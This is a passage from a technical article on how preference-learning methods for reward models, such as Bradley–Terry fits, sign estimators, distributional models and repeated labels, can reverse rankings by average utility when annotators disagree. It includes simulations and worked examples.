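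The direct solution uses no random labels, so one fit shows which ranking the method will converge to. Aiyer and Shao do a similar calculation for their ranking methods. They sum over all possible outcomes to find each response's expected score, then report the smallest difference between neighbours in the true order. A negative value means the method will get the ranking wrong however much data it receives.

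### What each measure of reversal misses

In this example, responses A, B, C and D have average utilities of 1, 0.2, 0 and −1. The table shows how the common measures change when the fitted ranking swaps one neighbouring pair.

| Swapped pair | Inverted pairs | Kendall's tau | Top-weighted tau | Gap-weighted accuracy | Top response | Utility lost by picking the top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
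| A and B | 1 of 6 | 0.67 | −0.05 | 87% | Wrong | 0.8 |
| B and C | 1 of 6 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 97% | Right | 0 |
| C and D | 1 of 6 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 84% | Right | 0 |

The reversal rate over pairs is the share of pairs that are inverted. Kendall's tau is the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of inverted ones, divided by the total number of pairs. Without ties, it equals 1 minus twice the reversal rate, so it adds no information. Tau is 1 for a perfect ranking, averages 0 for a random one, and is −1 for a complete reversal. Both measures have the same value for all three swaps in the table, although only the first swap would lead a developer to the wrong response.

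When some items are tied, tau no longer equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus one. Shejole and colleagues tested their method on 472 reading passages with known difficulty levels. It put 69.6% of pairs in the right order, which would correspond to a tau of 0.39 without ties, but they report 0.37. Passages of equal difficulty probably account for the difference, because a tied pair counts in tau's denominator but not in the accuracy figure. Experimenters can avoid the problem by planting utilities without ties.

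Gap-weighted accuracy, which Shejole and colleagues also report, weights each pair by its utility gap. Swapping B and C, which are nearly equal, lowers the score only slightly, while swapping C and D lowers it most. The score depends on how the utilities are spread out, so results from different sets of responses are hard to compare. A mistake at the bottom of the ranking also counts as much as an equally large one at the top.

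A top-weighted tau addresses that last point. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) studies how to spend a limited budget of human judgments to find the best of many translation systems. It weights each pair by the product of the two systems' weights, where a system's weight is 1 divided by the square of its rank. The pair A and B then makes up more than half the total weight, so swapping them pushes tau below zero. The weights reflect a judgment about which mistakes matter, so they need to be chosen before the results are known. The measure also ignores utility gaps, so swapping the top two lowers tau just as much when they are almost equal.

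Wrong top response is the share of runs in which a response other than the best one gets the highest score. It suits best-of-n selection from a fixed set, but it does not count reversals lower in the ranking, which matter when the best response is missing from the candidates. Exact-ranking error, which Aiyer and Shao use, counts a run as a failure if any pair is out of order, so it is the strictest of these measures and becomes stricter as the set grows. If each neighbouring pair had an independent 2% chance of a swap, the error would be 8% for five responses and 86% for a hundred.

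Some simulations plant a vector of feature weights for each annotator instead of separate utilities. Angular error is the angle between the fitted weights and the average planted weights. It doesn't depend on a particular set of responses, but for that reason it can overstate how many pairs the fit reverses. Aouad and colleagues measured an angle of 63° for the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit in their simulation. That angle would reverse 63/180, or 35%, of pairs if the feature differences between responses pointed equally in all directions, but the fit disagreed with the average utility on only 12% of pairs. Real responses vary much more along some features than others, and errors in the weights of features that hardly vary change few rankings.

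Utility lost is the average utility of the best available response minus that of the selected one. It comes closest to what a developer cares about, although an average can hide a large loss for a few annotators. It also depends on which candidates are available. Swapping B and C loses no utility when A is available, but loses 0.2 when only B and C are. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* uses a related measure. It has each proxy reward model select the best of n responses to each of 500 prompts, then averages the gold reward model's scores for the selections. This average has no natural zero, so it helps to also report the scores of a random pick and the best pick.

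No single measure is sufficient, but the share of inverted pairs and the utility lost together cover most purposes, because they show how common the mistakes are and how serious they are. If the simulation contains a pair that is expected in theory to flip, the most sensitive measure is how often that pair flips across runs, since the other pairs can't dilute it.

### Bias or bad luck?

With more data, chance reversals become less likely and systematic reversals become more likely. In the two-type example, the response with the lower average utility wins 52.6% of comparisons. The table compares this pair of responses with one in which the response with the higher average utility wins 52.6%, and it counts a tie as half a reversal.

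| Comparisons | Wrong order when the worse response wins 52.6% | Wrong order when the better response wins 52.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70% of runs | 30% of runs |
| 1,000 | 95% | 5% |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | About 1 in 10 million |

At 100 comparisons, both cases produce a mixture of right and wrong rankings. To tell them apart, the experimenter should repeat each setting with ten and a hundred times as many comparisons, keeping the mix of annotators and the proportions of the pairs the same, and check whether wrong rankings become more or less common.

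Aiyer and Shao's results show that testing at a single sample size can be misleading. They compared methods that rank five language models from repeated votes, with 4,000 runs per setting, on a population built from real chatbot votes. With 100,000 sampled contexts (a context is one user with one task), a method that simply averages its estimates recovered the full ranking in 2.8% of runs and a randomised method did so in 8.8%, so both appeared to fail. With 10 million contexts, the randomised method recovered the ranking in 99.98% of runs, while the averaging method never did. The exact calculation had already shown a difference between them, because the smallest gap between expected scores was −0.006 for the averaging method and 0.005 for the randomised one.

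Zouhar and colleagues call a procedure consistent, in the statistical sense, if its ranking converges to the true one as the budget grows. The sample-size test checks consistency empirically, but it becomes impractical when preferences are nearly even. If the worse response wins 50.1% of comparisons, the wrong order reaches 95% of runs only after about 680,000 comparisons. With far fewer comparisons, the reversal rate stays close to 50%. The direct solution is then the better guide, provided the fitting program is precise enough to resolve a tiny difference in scores. A reversal that takes this much data to detect may also matter little in a real dataset, where sampling error would decide the order anyway.

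### How certain is a reversal rate?

The reversal rate over runs is an estimate. If 70 of 100 runs contain a reversal, the 95% Wilson interval for the true rate is 60% to 78%. Quadrupling the number of runs roughly halves the interval's width.

Observing zero reversals does not imply a rate of zero. If the true rate were 3%, a series of 100 runs would still show no reversals 4.8% of the time (0.97 to the power of 100), so such a series can't exclude a rate near 3% at the usual 95% level. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after a series with no reversals is 3 divided by the number of runs, which gives 0.3% for 1,000 runs and 0.075% for 4,000. The rule is inaccurate for ten runs, where the exact limit is 26%. Shejole and colleagues used ten seeds in their sweeps, which can be enough to compare average values of tau but provides almost no information about rare reversals.

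An experimenter needs about 430 runs at each of two settings to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% in the share of runs with a reversal, at the usual significance level. Using the same random seeds for both settings often reduces that number, because some of the random variation then affects both alike and cancels out in the comparison.

The unit of analysis should be the run, not the pair. Four responses form six pairs, so 100 runs yield 600 pair outcomes, but these outcomes are not independent. The pairs in a run share the same labels and four scores, so one badly estimated score can invert several of them. The safe method is to calculate the share of inverted pairs in each run and base the interval on how that share varies between runs.

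The same reasoning applies to the layers of randomness within a run. If an experimenter drew one population of annotators and simulated its labels 1,000 times, the resulting interval would be narrow but would describe only that population. In their tests with added spammers, Shejole and colleagues used ten seeds to generate the spammers and ten to initialise the fit. Even if they ran all 100 combinations, they had only ten independent sets of spammers. A claim about populations in general requires simulating many populations. Claims about neural networks also require training from many sets of random initial weights, since two networks that start from different weights can rank close responses differently after training on the same data.

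### A complete simulation

The specification below is small enough to run on a laptop and includes all three controls. It embeds the two-type example in the set of four responses from the table of measures.

- Responses: A, B, C and D have average utilities of 1, 0.2, 0 and −1.
- Annotators: 70% belong to type 1 and 30% to type 2. They differ only about B, which is worth 0.2 − 1.2h to type 1 and 0.2 + 2.8h to type 2. The deviations cancel because 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.3 × 2.8.
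- Labels: each label comes from a newly drawn annotator, who makes a single comparison under the Bradley–Terry rule with T = 1. There is no label noise.
- Pairs: each of the six pairs receives m comparisons, with m = 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The totals are 600, 6,000 and 60,000.
- Fit: each response has one free score, starting at zero. Newton's method minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, summed over all labels, plus 10⁻⁶ times the sum of the squared scores, until every component of the gradient is below 10⁻⁶.
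- Scoring: a run contains a B–C reversal if C's score exceeds B's. Scores within 10⁻⁶ of each other are a tie and count as half a reversal.
- Runs: 2,000 seeds for each combination of m with h = 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. This gives a 95% interval of at most about 2 percentage points on either side.

At h = 1, type 1 prefers C to B by 1 unit and type 2 prefers B to C by 3, as in the two-type example. Dropping A and D at h = 1 gives the population that should fail, with the reversal rates shown in the earlier table of sample sizes. Setting h = 0 gives the homogeneous control.

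The results are predictable without running the program. Every pair has the same number of comparisons, so the fitted order is simply the order of total wins, by the argument given earlier for Borda scores. At h = 1, one round of the six comparisons gives C on average 0.060 more wins than B, with a standard deviation of 1.36. After 1,000 rounds, C's expected lead is 60 wins and the standard deviation is 43, so C finishes ahead in about 92% of runs. The same calculation gives the other entries:

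| h | 600 comparisons | 6,000 | 60,000 | Unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 0.2% | Under 0.01% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 37% | 15% | 0.04% | 0% |
| 1 | 67% | 92% | Over 99.9% | 100% |

The table shows the fraction of runs in which B and C are reversed. A program whose results differ from these rates by more than the sampling error contains a mistake. The other five pairs are almost never inverted, so the exact-ranking error is nearly equal to the rate in the table, and the share of inverted pairs is about one sixth of that rate.

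With only 600 comparisons, an experimenter would see the reversal rate climb steadily with h and could not tell that the cause changes. The larger samples show that the reversals at h = 0.75 come from sampling error and those at h = 1 come from bias. The direct solution at h = 1, with C's score set to zero, gives scores of 0.85 for A, −0.07 for B and −0.89 for D. Solving for other values of h shows that B and C swap ranks at about h = 0.86.

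B starts to lose most of its direct comparisons with C a little earlier, at about h = 0.79. Between the two values, B's results against A and D keep it ahead of C in the fitted ranking. A simulation with only B and C would therefore produce reversals at settings where the four-response version produces none, even though the annotators and their utilities are the same.

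## How does disagreement among annotators change the reversal rate, and can a different loss help?

The four-response simulation used an invented number for the heterogeneity setting h. Aouad and colleagues instead took the disagreement in their simulation from language-model personas judging real chatbot answers. They then tested a replacement for the Bradley–Terry loss on the same planted utilities.

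### Two hundred personas

Each persona is a "digital twin", a language model prompted with one person's answers to a survey of about 500 questions. Toubia and colleagues had built more than 2,500 of these from a US panel, and Aouad and colleagues used 200. They chose half at random and half with a clustering method meant to pick representatives of different kinds of respondent. We discuss later how closely such personas match the people they are based on.

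The personas judged 43,834 pairs of answers from a public dataset of helpfulness comparisons. For each persona and pair, GPT-4o-mini received the survey summary and had to reply "1" or "2". The experimenters recorded the probability of each reply instead of a single choice. For example, when a user complained about a mean boss, one persona preferred an answer full of follow-up questions to a curt guess with a probability of 85%, and another preferred it with a probability of exactly 50%. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, these probabilities correspond to utility gaps of about 1.7 and 0.

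To turn the probabilities into utilities, the experimenters represented each answer as 2,880 numbers from the last layer of another language model, gpt-oss-20b. A persona's utility for an answer is a weighted sum of those numbers, with one set of weights fitted per persona. The fitted weights reproduced held-out probabilities with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.08, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 0.69. The experimenters then used the 200 sets of weights as the planted truth and their average as the target, so an imperfect fit to GPT-4o-mini's replies makes the personas less realistic but doesn't affect the scoring.

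To generate the training data, they drew 4,000 simulated users with replacement from the 200 personas and had each user label five pairs, for 20,000 labels in total. The paper's headline results are for 200,000 labels, presumably from a larger draw. They then raised the heterogeneity by multiplying the variance of the personas' weights while keeping the average fixed. The replacement loss is the sign estimator. The table gives the angle between the fitted and average weights, and the share of the 43,834 pairs whose ranking the fit reverses.

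| Variance multiplied by | Angle, standard fit | Angle, sign estimator | Pairs reversed, standard fit | Pairs reversed, sign estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.2° | 41.6° | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| 4 | 65.9° | 43.4° | 12.6% | 8.9% |
| 8 | 70.9° | 47.1° | 15.4% | 10.0% |
| 12 | 74.4° | 49.7° | 18.2% | 11.2% |

More disagreement produces more reversals. From the first row to the second, every deviation doubles, but the standard fit's reversal rate rises by only one percentage point. Extending the line through those two rows back to zero variance suggests that the standard fit would still reverse about 11% of pairs if all the personas agreed.

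That extrapolation is rough, but the personas' similarity supports it. On a randomly chosen question, two personas' choice probabilities differ by 10 percentage points on average. If one persona chooses a response with a probability of 60% and the other with 70%, averaging their probabilities gives 65.0%, while averaging their utility gaps first gives 65.2%. Such a small discrepancy can hardly flip a pair unless its average utilities are nearly tied. Most of the reversals in the first row therefore probably come from the difficulty of estimating 2,880 weights from noisy labels. A homogeneous control, in which all 200 personas share the average weights, would settle whether they do, but the published settings go no lower than the original variance.

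The increase from the first row to the last, 6.6 percentage points for the standard fit and 3.0 for the sign estimator, is better evidence about disagreement. However, part of this increase occurs because wider deviations also push the pooled votes towards an even split, which leaves less information in each label.

### The sign estimator

The replacement loss assumes that annotators deviate symmetrically from the average utility gap. If the average gap for a pair of responses is t and each annotator's own gap is t + δ, symmetry means that every δ is as common as −δ. Suppose two annotators have deviations of 3 and −3. If t is 0, they pick the first response with probabilities σ(3) and σ(−3), which add up to 1, so their votes split evenly on average. If t is 0.2, the probabilities become σ(3.2) = 96.1% and σ(−2.8) = 5.7%, which average 50.9%. Any two opposite deviations likewise average above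 50% when t is positive, so the response with the higher average utility always wins most of the pair's comparisons.

The standard fit can still get such a pair wrong, because it has to compromise between pairs. Aouad and colleagues give an example with two features in which half the annotators have weights of 2 and −1 and the other half have weights of 0 and 1, so the average weights are 1 and 0. By their formula for annotators' influence, the half with larger weights has less influence, so the standard fit ends up about 13° away from the average even with unlimited data. If the first response in a pair is lower by 0.1 on feature 1 and higher by 1 on feature 2, its average utility is 0.1 lower and it wins only 48.1% of comparisons, but the standard fit scores it higher.

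The sign estimator fixes this by minimizing the 0–1 loss, which is the share of labels for which the rejected response has the higher score. For a single pair, this loss is lowest when the scores follow the majority. Under symmetry, the average-utility ranking follows the majority on every pair, so no other ranking can have a lower loss.

A count is hard to minimise, because a small change in the weights usually leaves it unchanged and training gets no hint about which way to move. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. Aouad and colleagues therefore use a smooth approximation in which each label contributes

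σ(−λ × (score of chosen response − score of rejected response)).

They start at λ = 1, where the curve is gentle, and raise λ by 2% at a time to 15, where the curve is close to a step from 0 to 1. This loss never exceeds 1. If the rejected response scores ten points higher, the standard loss is about 10, so a few such labels can dominate the fit, whereas under the sign estimator they count the same as any other mistake. Convex losses such as the hinge loss are easier to minimise but, according to the paper, would essentially bring back the original bias.

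Fitting by counting mistakes recovers only the direction of the average weights, not their length, so a developer using reinforcement learning has to retune the penalty for drifting from the original model. The method also learns more slowly than an ordinary fit. Its guaranteed angular error shrinks with the cube root of the number of labels, so halving it takes eight times as many labels. An ordinary fit needs four times as many to halve its distance from its limit, but that limit can be the wrong ranking. Earlier methods that make similarly weak assumptions are far slower, needing roughly 2ᵈ times as many labels to halve their error when there are d features.

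In the persona experiment, the sign estimator reduced the angle from 63° to about 41° and the reversal rate from 11.6% to 8.2%. The paper's text describes the drop in reversals as a 40% reduction, but the figures in its table give 29%. The personas don't satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the method tolerates some departure from it. However, if most of the reversals at the original variance are estimation errors, part of the gain may come from differences in training. The experimenters tuned the learning rates separately, using 0.01 for the sign estimator and 0.0001 for the standard fit.

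The ICML 2026 version of the paper adds real human-feedback datasets, on which Aouad and colleagues report more accurate predictions than the standard method. That accuracy is useful to a developer but is weaker evidence about reversals. The 0–1 loss is the rate of wrong predictions, so a method that minimises it should predict labels well whether or not its ranking matches average utility.

### When the deviations are lopsided

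The two-type population from the earlier sections violates the symmetry assumption. The average gap is −0.2, so the deviations are +1.2 for the 70% majority and −2.8 for the minority. Response 1 wins most comparisons, so the sign estimator ranks it first, just as the standard fit does.

The sign estimator can also reverse a pair that the standard fit ranks correctly. The table compares the two methods with unlimited data, in populations described earlier.

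| Planted population | Pair | Standard fit | Sign estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, symmetric deviations | The pair described above | Reversed | Correct |
| Three responses, groups of 60%, 30% and 10% | A and B | Reversed | Correct |
| Four responses, h = 0.82 | B and C | Correct | Reversed |
| Four responses, h = 1 | B and C | Reversed | Reversed |

In the third row, C beats B in 50.3% of their direct comparisons. The sign estimator follows that majority, whereas the standard fit also counts their results against A and D. The sign estimator therefore replaces an error that depends on the other responses with one that depends on how lopsided opinion is about the pair. It does not solve cases like the Pell Grant example, in which a minority has much more at stake than the majority.

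The gap in utility between two responses must also vary symmetrically across annotators, and the paper's assumption doesn't guarantee this when utilities are not weighted sums of features. It requires only that the deviations from the average be symmetric for each response separately. Suppose three equally common types of annotator value response 1 at −0.9, 0.1 and 1.1, and response 2 at 0, 1 and −1. The deviations for each response are −1, 0 and 1, in a different order, so they are symmetric. Response 1 has the higher average, by 0.1, but wins only 49.0% of comparisons, because two types prefer response 2 by 0.9 and the third prefers response 1 by 2.1. In the linear model used for the experiment, the assumption applies to all the weights jointly, which rules out this kind of reversal.

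The sign estimator also requires annotators to be somewhat inconsistent. Deviations are symmetric in both populations from the impossibility proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues. But if annotators always choose the response they value more, they split evenly between A and B, so there is no majority for the sign estimator to use. If they chose according to the Bradley–Terry rule, B would win 61% of comparisons in the population where it has the higher average utility and 39% in the other, and the sign estimator would rank the responses correctly in both.

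Shirali and colleagues propose a loss that doesn't need symmetry, for methods that train the chatbot directly on preferences without a separate reward model. It requires a label from every annotator type on each pair and uses only the pairs on which all types agree. This works because σ(z)/σ(−z) = eᶻ. When people choose independently, the odds of a unanimous vote for one response over the other are the product of their individual odds, so their utility gaps add up in the exponent. In the two-type population, a panel of seven majority and three minority members has a total gap of 7 × 1 − 3 × 3 = −2. Unanimous panels therefore correctly favour response 2 by about 7 to 1, but only about one panel in 10,000 is unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that no loss of this direct kind can use the remaining data and still converge to the right answer.

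Extra information about each choice, such as decision time, can also help avoid reversals. People with strong preferences tend to decide faster, and *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* uses this to estimate the average utility gap even if each annotator appears only once. Under its choice model, scaled to match the Bradley–Terry rule here, the minority in the two-type population would on average take about 65% as long to decide as the majority.

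### Fitting groups of annotators

In the two-type population, a developer who knew each annotator's type could fit each type separately. These fits would give gaps of 1 and −3, and their weighted average is the correct −0.2. When the types are unknown, the developer can try to infer them from the labels.

Aouad and colleagues tested an algorithm of this kind on their personas. It starts with several slightly different copies of the standard fit. It assigns each user to the copy that best explains their labels, refits each copy to its users, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. The final estimate is the average of the groups' weights, with larger groups counting for more. Two groups gave better results than the standard fit, but three and five groups did worse than two, and the sign estimator did better than all of them. They suggest that splitting the data leaves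 too little for each group, or that the algorithm settles on a poor grouping.

Five labels per user also give little information about which group someone belongs to. Suppose two groups differ by 10 percentage points on every pair, with one group choosing a given response 55% of the time and the other 45%. Even with both groups' preferences known exactly, five labels would identify the right group only 59% of the time, against 50% for a guess. The experiment therefore shows that grouping works poorly with short records, and longer ones might change the result. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that the label format is also a problem, and that annotators should compare three responses at a time instead of two.

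Grouping raters looks more favourable in a smaller simulation. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, programmed three groups of 20 raters. The first group prefers concise answers of 20 to 35 words, the second detailed answers of 60 to 90 words, and the third technical answers of 40 to 60 words. The raters made 971 comparisons on 20 prompts. The researchers clustered the raters by the content and length of the answers they chose, then trained one reward model per cluster. They used raters held out from training to compare these models with a single model trained on all the data.

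| Group | Accuracy of one pooled model | Accuracy of separate models |
|---|---|---|
| First | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Second | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Third | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| All raters | 46.9% | 67.9% |

The separate models are clearly better at predicting each group's choices. They also narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points, but the evidence for this is weak. A quarter of the raters made about 240 test comparisons, or about 80 per group. With so few, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 9 points between the best and worst of three equally well-served groups. The single model's pooled accuracy of 46.9% is within one standard error of 50%, so it seems to have learned almost nothing.

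Gopinadh and colleagues call the setting noise-free, although their raters follow their group's preference only 80% to 85% of the time. They attribute the pooled model's failure to a majority overwhelming two minorities, but each of the three groups has 20 raters. Their reward model is a linear function of the answer's features, so it may not be able to represent a preference for medium-length answers, whoever provides the labels. Because the raters follow rules about length and style instead of numerical utilities, there is no average utility to compare with the fitted ranking. The study shows that one model can't satisfy groups with opposite tastes, but it doesn't show a reversal.

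### Fitting the spread of utilities

Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, keeps a single model but makes it output a range of utilities for each response. In the simpler version, the model gives each response a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and treats a comparison as a contest between two random draws. If an annotator chose a over b, the loss is

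−log Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which plays the role that σ plays in the Bradley–Terry loss. A second version replaces the normal distribution with a set of evenly spaced utility values and learns a probability for each.

The spread is mainly a diagnostic. Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise it as

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within a response).

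An r² near 1 means that the response accounts for nearly all the variation in utility, and a low r² suggests that a hidden factor, such as who is judging, also affects it. In the paper's one-dimensional simulation, annotators disagree only about responses numbered 0.8 and above. The planted utilities there have an r² of 0.34, so disagreement about a fifth of the responses accounts for about two thirds of the variation.

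On their real comparisons, r² fell when they mixed the labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The normal version gave 0.89 for helpfulness alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone and 0.53 for the mixture. The other version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the mixture, but the same value of 0.53 came from mixed labels in the normal version and from harmlessness labels alone in the other. An r² value is therefore informative only when compared with values from other datasets fitted the same way.

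Detecting disagreement does not correct the ranking. In the two-type population, response 1 wins more than half its comparisons, and the formula can only reproduce this if response 1 has the higher mean, whatever the standard deviations. The researchers instead use the spread to rank cautiously. They score each response by the value it has a 99% chance of exceeding, which for a normal distribution is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the normal-distribution version preferred the harmful answer in 30.5% of cases when ranking by the mean and 20.3% when ranking cautiously. For the other version, the rate fell from 32.1% to 13.4%. Both versions did worse than the standard model's 25.1% when ranking by the mean, so the improvement comes entirely from the cautious rule.

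That rule can increase reversals if the target is average utility. Applied to the true means and variances in the one-dimensional simulation, it would put all the disputed responses at the bottom, with the best of them last. It would invert 36% of pairs, compared with 16% for the standard fit. This caution makes sense when annotators disagree about whether an answer is dangerous, but the rule also penalises an answer that greatly helps half the users and does nothing for the others.

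*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* addresses a different weakness, which is that comparisons alone cannot determine the means and standard deviations of the utilities. Doubling all the means and standard deviations leaves every choice probability the same, and so does adding a constant to all the means. The paper adds two labels per response, called anchors, which record whether its utility exceeds a low threshold and a high one. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response's utility exceeds them with probabilities of 84% and 50%. A normal variable exceeds its mean half the time, so the mean is 1. It exceeds the point one standard deviation below its mean 84% of the time, so that point is −1 and the standard deviation is 2. Training minimises the comparison loss plus a weighted loss on the anchor labels.

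In the paper's simulation, the model with two anchors recovered both the planted means and the planted variances, and models trained only on comparisons did not. This test favours the model because the planted utilities follow the normal distribution it assumes. Normal deviations are symmetric, so the simulation doesn't test lopsided populations like the two-type example. Anchors would only partly help with those, because with a lower threshold of −1, a response worth −3 to a minority gets the same labels as one worth −30.

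The experiments on real data also test something slightly different, because existing datasets rarely contain anchor labels. The researchers generated these labels by thresholding a single score per response from another reward model or a language-model judge, which adds information about quality but not about how much people disagree. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge and MultiPref as the training data, accuracy was 80.4% on RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for the standard model, and 58.2% on PPE-P, compared with 59.3%. Rescaling or shifting all the means does not change their order, so any improvement in ranking probably comes more from the judge's opinion of each response than from a better estimate of the spread.

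## Does asking each annotator more than once prevent reversals?

Asking annotators to repeat an ordinary comparison can show how strongly they feel, because those with weak preferences contradict themselves more often. Anchors can show this too, but they require a new kind of label. Aiyer and Shao work out how many repeats are enough to recover the ranking by average utility, and how to combine the answers.

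### Two populations with the same win rate

Suppose everyone in a uniform population picks response A over response B with probability 0.52. In a divided population, 70% of annotators pick A with probability 0.731 and the other 30% with probability 0.028. A wins 52% of comparisons in both populations.

The average utilities are very different. In the uniform population, everyone's utility gap is log(0.52/0.48), so A is ahead by 0.08. In the divided population, the majority prefers A by 1 and the minority prefers B by 3.56, so A's average utility is 0.37 below B's. The ordinary fit ranks A first in both cases, which is a reversal in the divided population. If each annotator compares the pair twice, the answers differ:

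| Two answers from one annotator | Uniform population | Divided population |
|---|---|---|
| A both times | 27.0% | 37.4% |
| A once and B once | 49.9% | 29.1% |
| B both times | 23.0% | 33.4% |

With 200 annotators, the share who contradict themselves would identify the right population more than 99% of the time.

The ordinary fit can't use this information because it treats the two answers as separate labels, and A still wins 52% of them. Gölz and colleagues prove more generally that their lower limit on distortion still applies when each annotator makes several comparisons. Their result covers any rule that rarely selects a response that loses to every other one head to head, including the ordinary procedure and Nash learning. A method can benefit from repeats only if it keeps each annotator's answers together.

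Two answers per annotator are also not always enough. Suppose 80% of annotators pick A with probability 0.6 and 20% with probability 0.1. A wins half of all comparisons, and its average utility is 0.115 below B's. Swapping the names of the two responses gives a second population, in which 80% pick A with probability 0.4 and 20% with probability 0.9. A's average utility is then 0.115 above B's, but in both populations 29% of annotators pick A twice, 29% pick B twice and 42% split. A third answer distinguishes the two populations, because 17.3% of annotators pick A three times in the first and 19.7% do in the second.

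### A partial correction from two answers

Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same person to adjust the ordinary fit. If g is the fitted score gap, their model predicts that A wins with probability

σ(g) + (α/2) × σ″(g) × V,

where V is the variance of the annotators' utility gaps, σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function, and α sets the strength of the correction. They estimate V as the share of annotators who pick A twice, minus the square of A's win rate, all divided by the square of σ's slope at g. The numerator is 0 in the uniform population and 0.104 in the divided one.

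The theory behind the formula sets α to 1. In the divided population, that value moves the fitted gap from 0.08 to 0.14 (taking the solution nearest zero), which is further from the true gap of −0.37. An α of 3 gives −0.29, which is close to the true gap and puts the two options in the right order. Shirali and colleagues also found that values above 1 worked better in a simulation with three types of annotator.

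However, a stronger correction can create reversals. In the earlier example of symmetric disagreement, half the annotators had a gap of 3.2 and half had a gap of −2.8. Setting α = 1 gives a fitted gap of 0.21, very close to the true gap of 0.2, but α = 3 puts the wrong response slightly ahead. The right strength depends on the shape of the disagreement, which cannot be fully determined from two answers per person.

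The same paper tests another use of repeated labels, on real chatbot comparisons relabelled with three simulated annotator types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. For each pair, the researchers redrew all three types' answers until the answers agreed, then trained on the agreed label. The resulting reward model ranked 93.9% of test pairs in the same order as the average utility, compared with 89.6% for a model trained on one label from a random type. Simulated answers are free, but a developer would have to pay annotators for every round that ended in disagreement.

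### How many answers are enough?

Suppose an annotator picks A with probability p and answers d times. Any particular sequence with w choices of A has probability p^w (1 − p)^(d−w). This is a polynomial in p of degree d, so the data depend on the population only through its first d moments, the averages of p, p², ..., p^d. If two populations share these moments, no method can distinguish them, even with unlimited annotators.

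The annotator's utility gap is log(p / (1 − p)) / β, where β measures how reliably choices follow utilities. This is not a polynomial, so its average can differ between two populations that share their first d moments. Aiyer and Shao calculate by how much. Let E_d be the largest error of the best polynomial of degree d that approximates the gap over all allowed values of p. They construct two mirror-image populations that produce identical data but have average gaps of at least E_d in opposite directions. They also show that

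E_d ≥ 2r^k / (βk), where r = tanh(β/4) and k is the smallest odd number above d.

Their utilities lie between 0 and 1. For β = 1, the formula gives a limit of 0.0098 for one or two answers per annotator, 0.00035 for three or four, and 0.000015 for five or six. So no method can guarantee the right order for an average gap of 0.005 with fewer than three answers per annotator. The second answer does not lower the limit, for the same reason that two answers could not separate the swapped populations above.

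Each further pair of answers divides the limit by a roughly constant factor, so the number of answers needed from each annotator in the worst case grows only as log(1/gap). Aiyer and Shao give three methods that achieve this rate. The number of annotators needed still grows at least as 1/gap², so small gaps require many people.

### Why averaging the obvious estimates fails

Aiyer and Shao use their methods to rank language models. In each context, one user compares a model with a fixed reference model d times on the same task. Every method then estimates the utility gap in each context, averages the estimates for each model, and ranks the models by those averages.

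If a model wins w of the d comparisons, the maximum-likelihood estimate of its gap is log(w / (d − w)) / β. The estimate is infinite if the model wins all or none of them. Since true gaps lie between −1 and 1, the obvious fix is to cut the estimates off at those values.

The cut-off introduces a bias. If a user's true gap is 1, the method trims every overestimate but leaves the underestimates alone. With four answers and β = 1, the average estimate is 0.64 for a user with a gap of 1 and −0.36 for a user with a gap of −0.5. If 35% of users have a gap of 1 and 65% have a gap of −0.5, the true average is +0.025, but the method converges to −0.009 and reverses the pair. With one answer per user, it would converge to +0.003, which gives the right order, so asking more often can make this method worse.

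The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√d because the random variation in a user's win share shrinks at that rate. The order is reliable only once the bias is smaller than the average gap, which takes about 1/gap² answers from each user. Adding more users does not help, because they all contribute the same bias.

### Three methods that need fewer answers

The harmonic method replaces the logarithm with

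(H_w − H_{d−w}) / β, where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H_0 = 0.

This is always finite. For β = 1, four wins out of four give 2.08 and three out of four give 0.83. Its average over the possible outcomes is

(1/β) × Σ (p^k − (1 − p)^k) / k, summed from k = 1 to d.

The infinite sum equals the true utility gap, so the bias consists only of the missing terms, which add up to at most 2σ(β)^(d+1) / (β(d + 1)(1 − σ(β))). For large d, each extra answer multiplies this bound by roughly σ(β), or 0.73 for β = 1.

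The table applies the formula to the uniform and divided populations, with an unlimited number of annotators.

| Answers per annotator | Estimated gap, uniform population | Estimated gap, divided population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| 5 | 0.078 | 0.014 |
| 6 | 0.079 | −0.011 |
| 10 | 0.080 | −0.099 |
| 50 | 0.080 | −0.335 |
| Unlimited | 0.080 | −0.369 |

With one or two answers per annotator, the sum is proportional to 2p − 1, so the method orders the responses by win rate and makes the same ranking error as the ordinary fit. It needs six answers per annotator to rank the divided population correctly, although two are enough to show that the populations differ.

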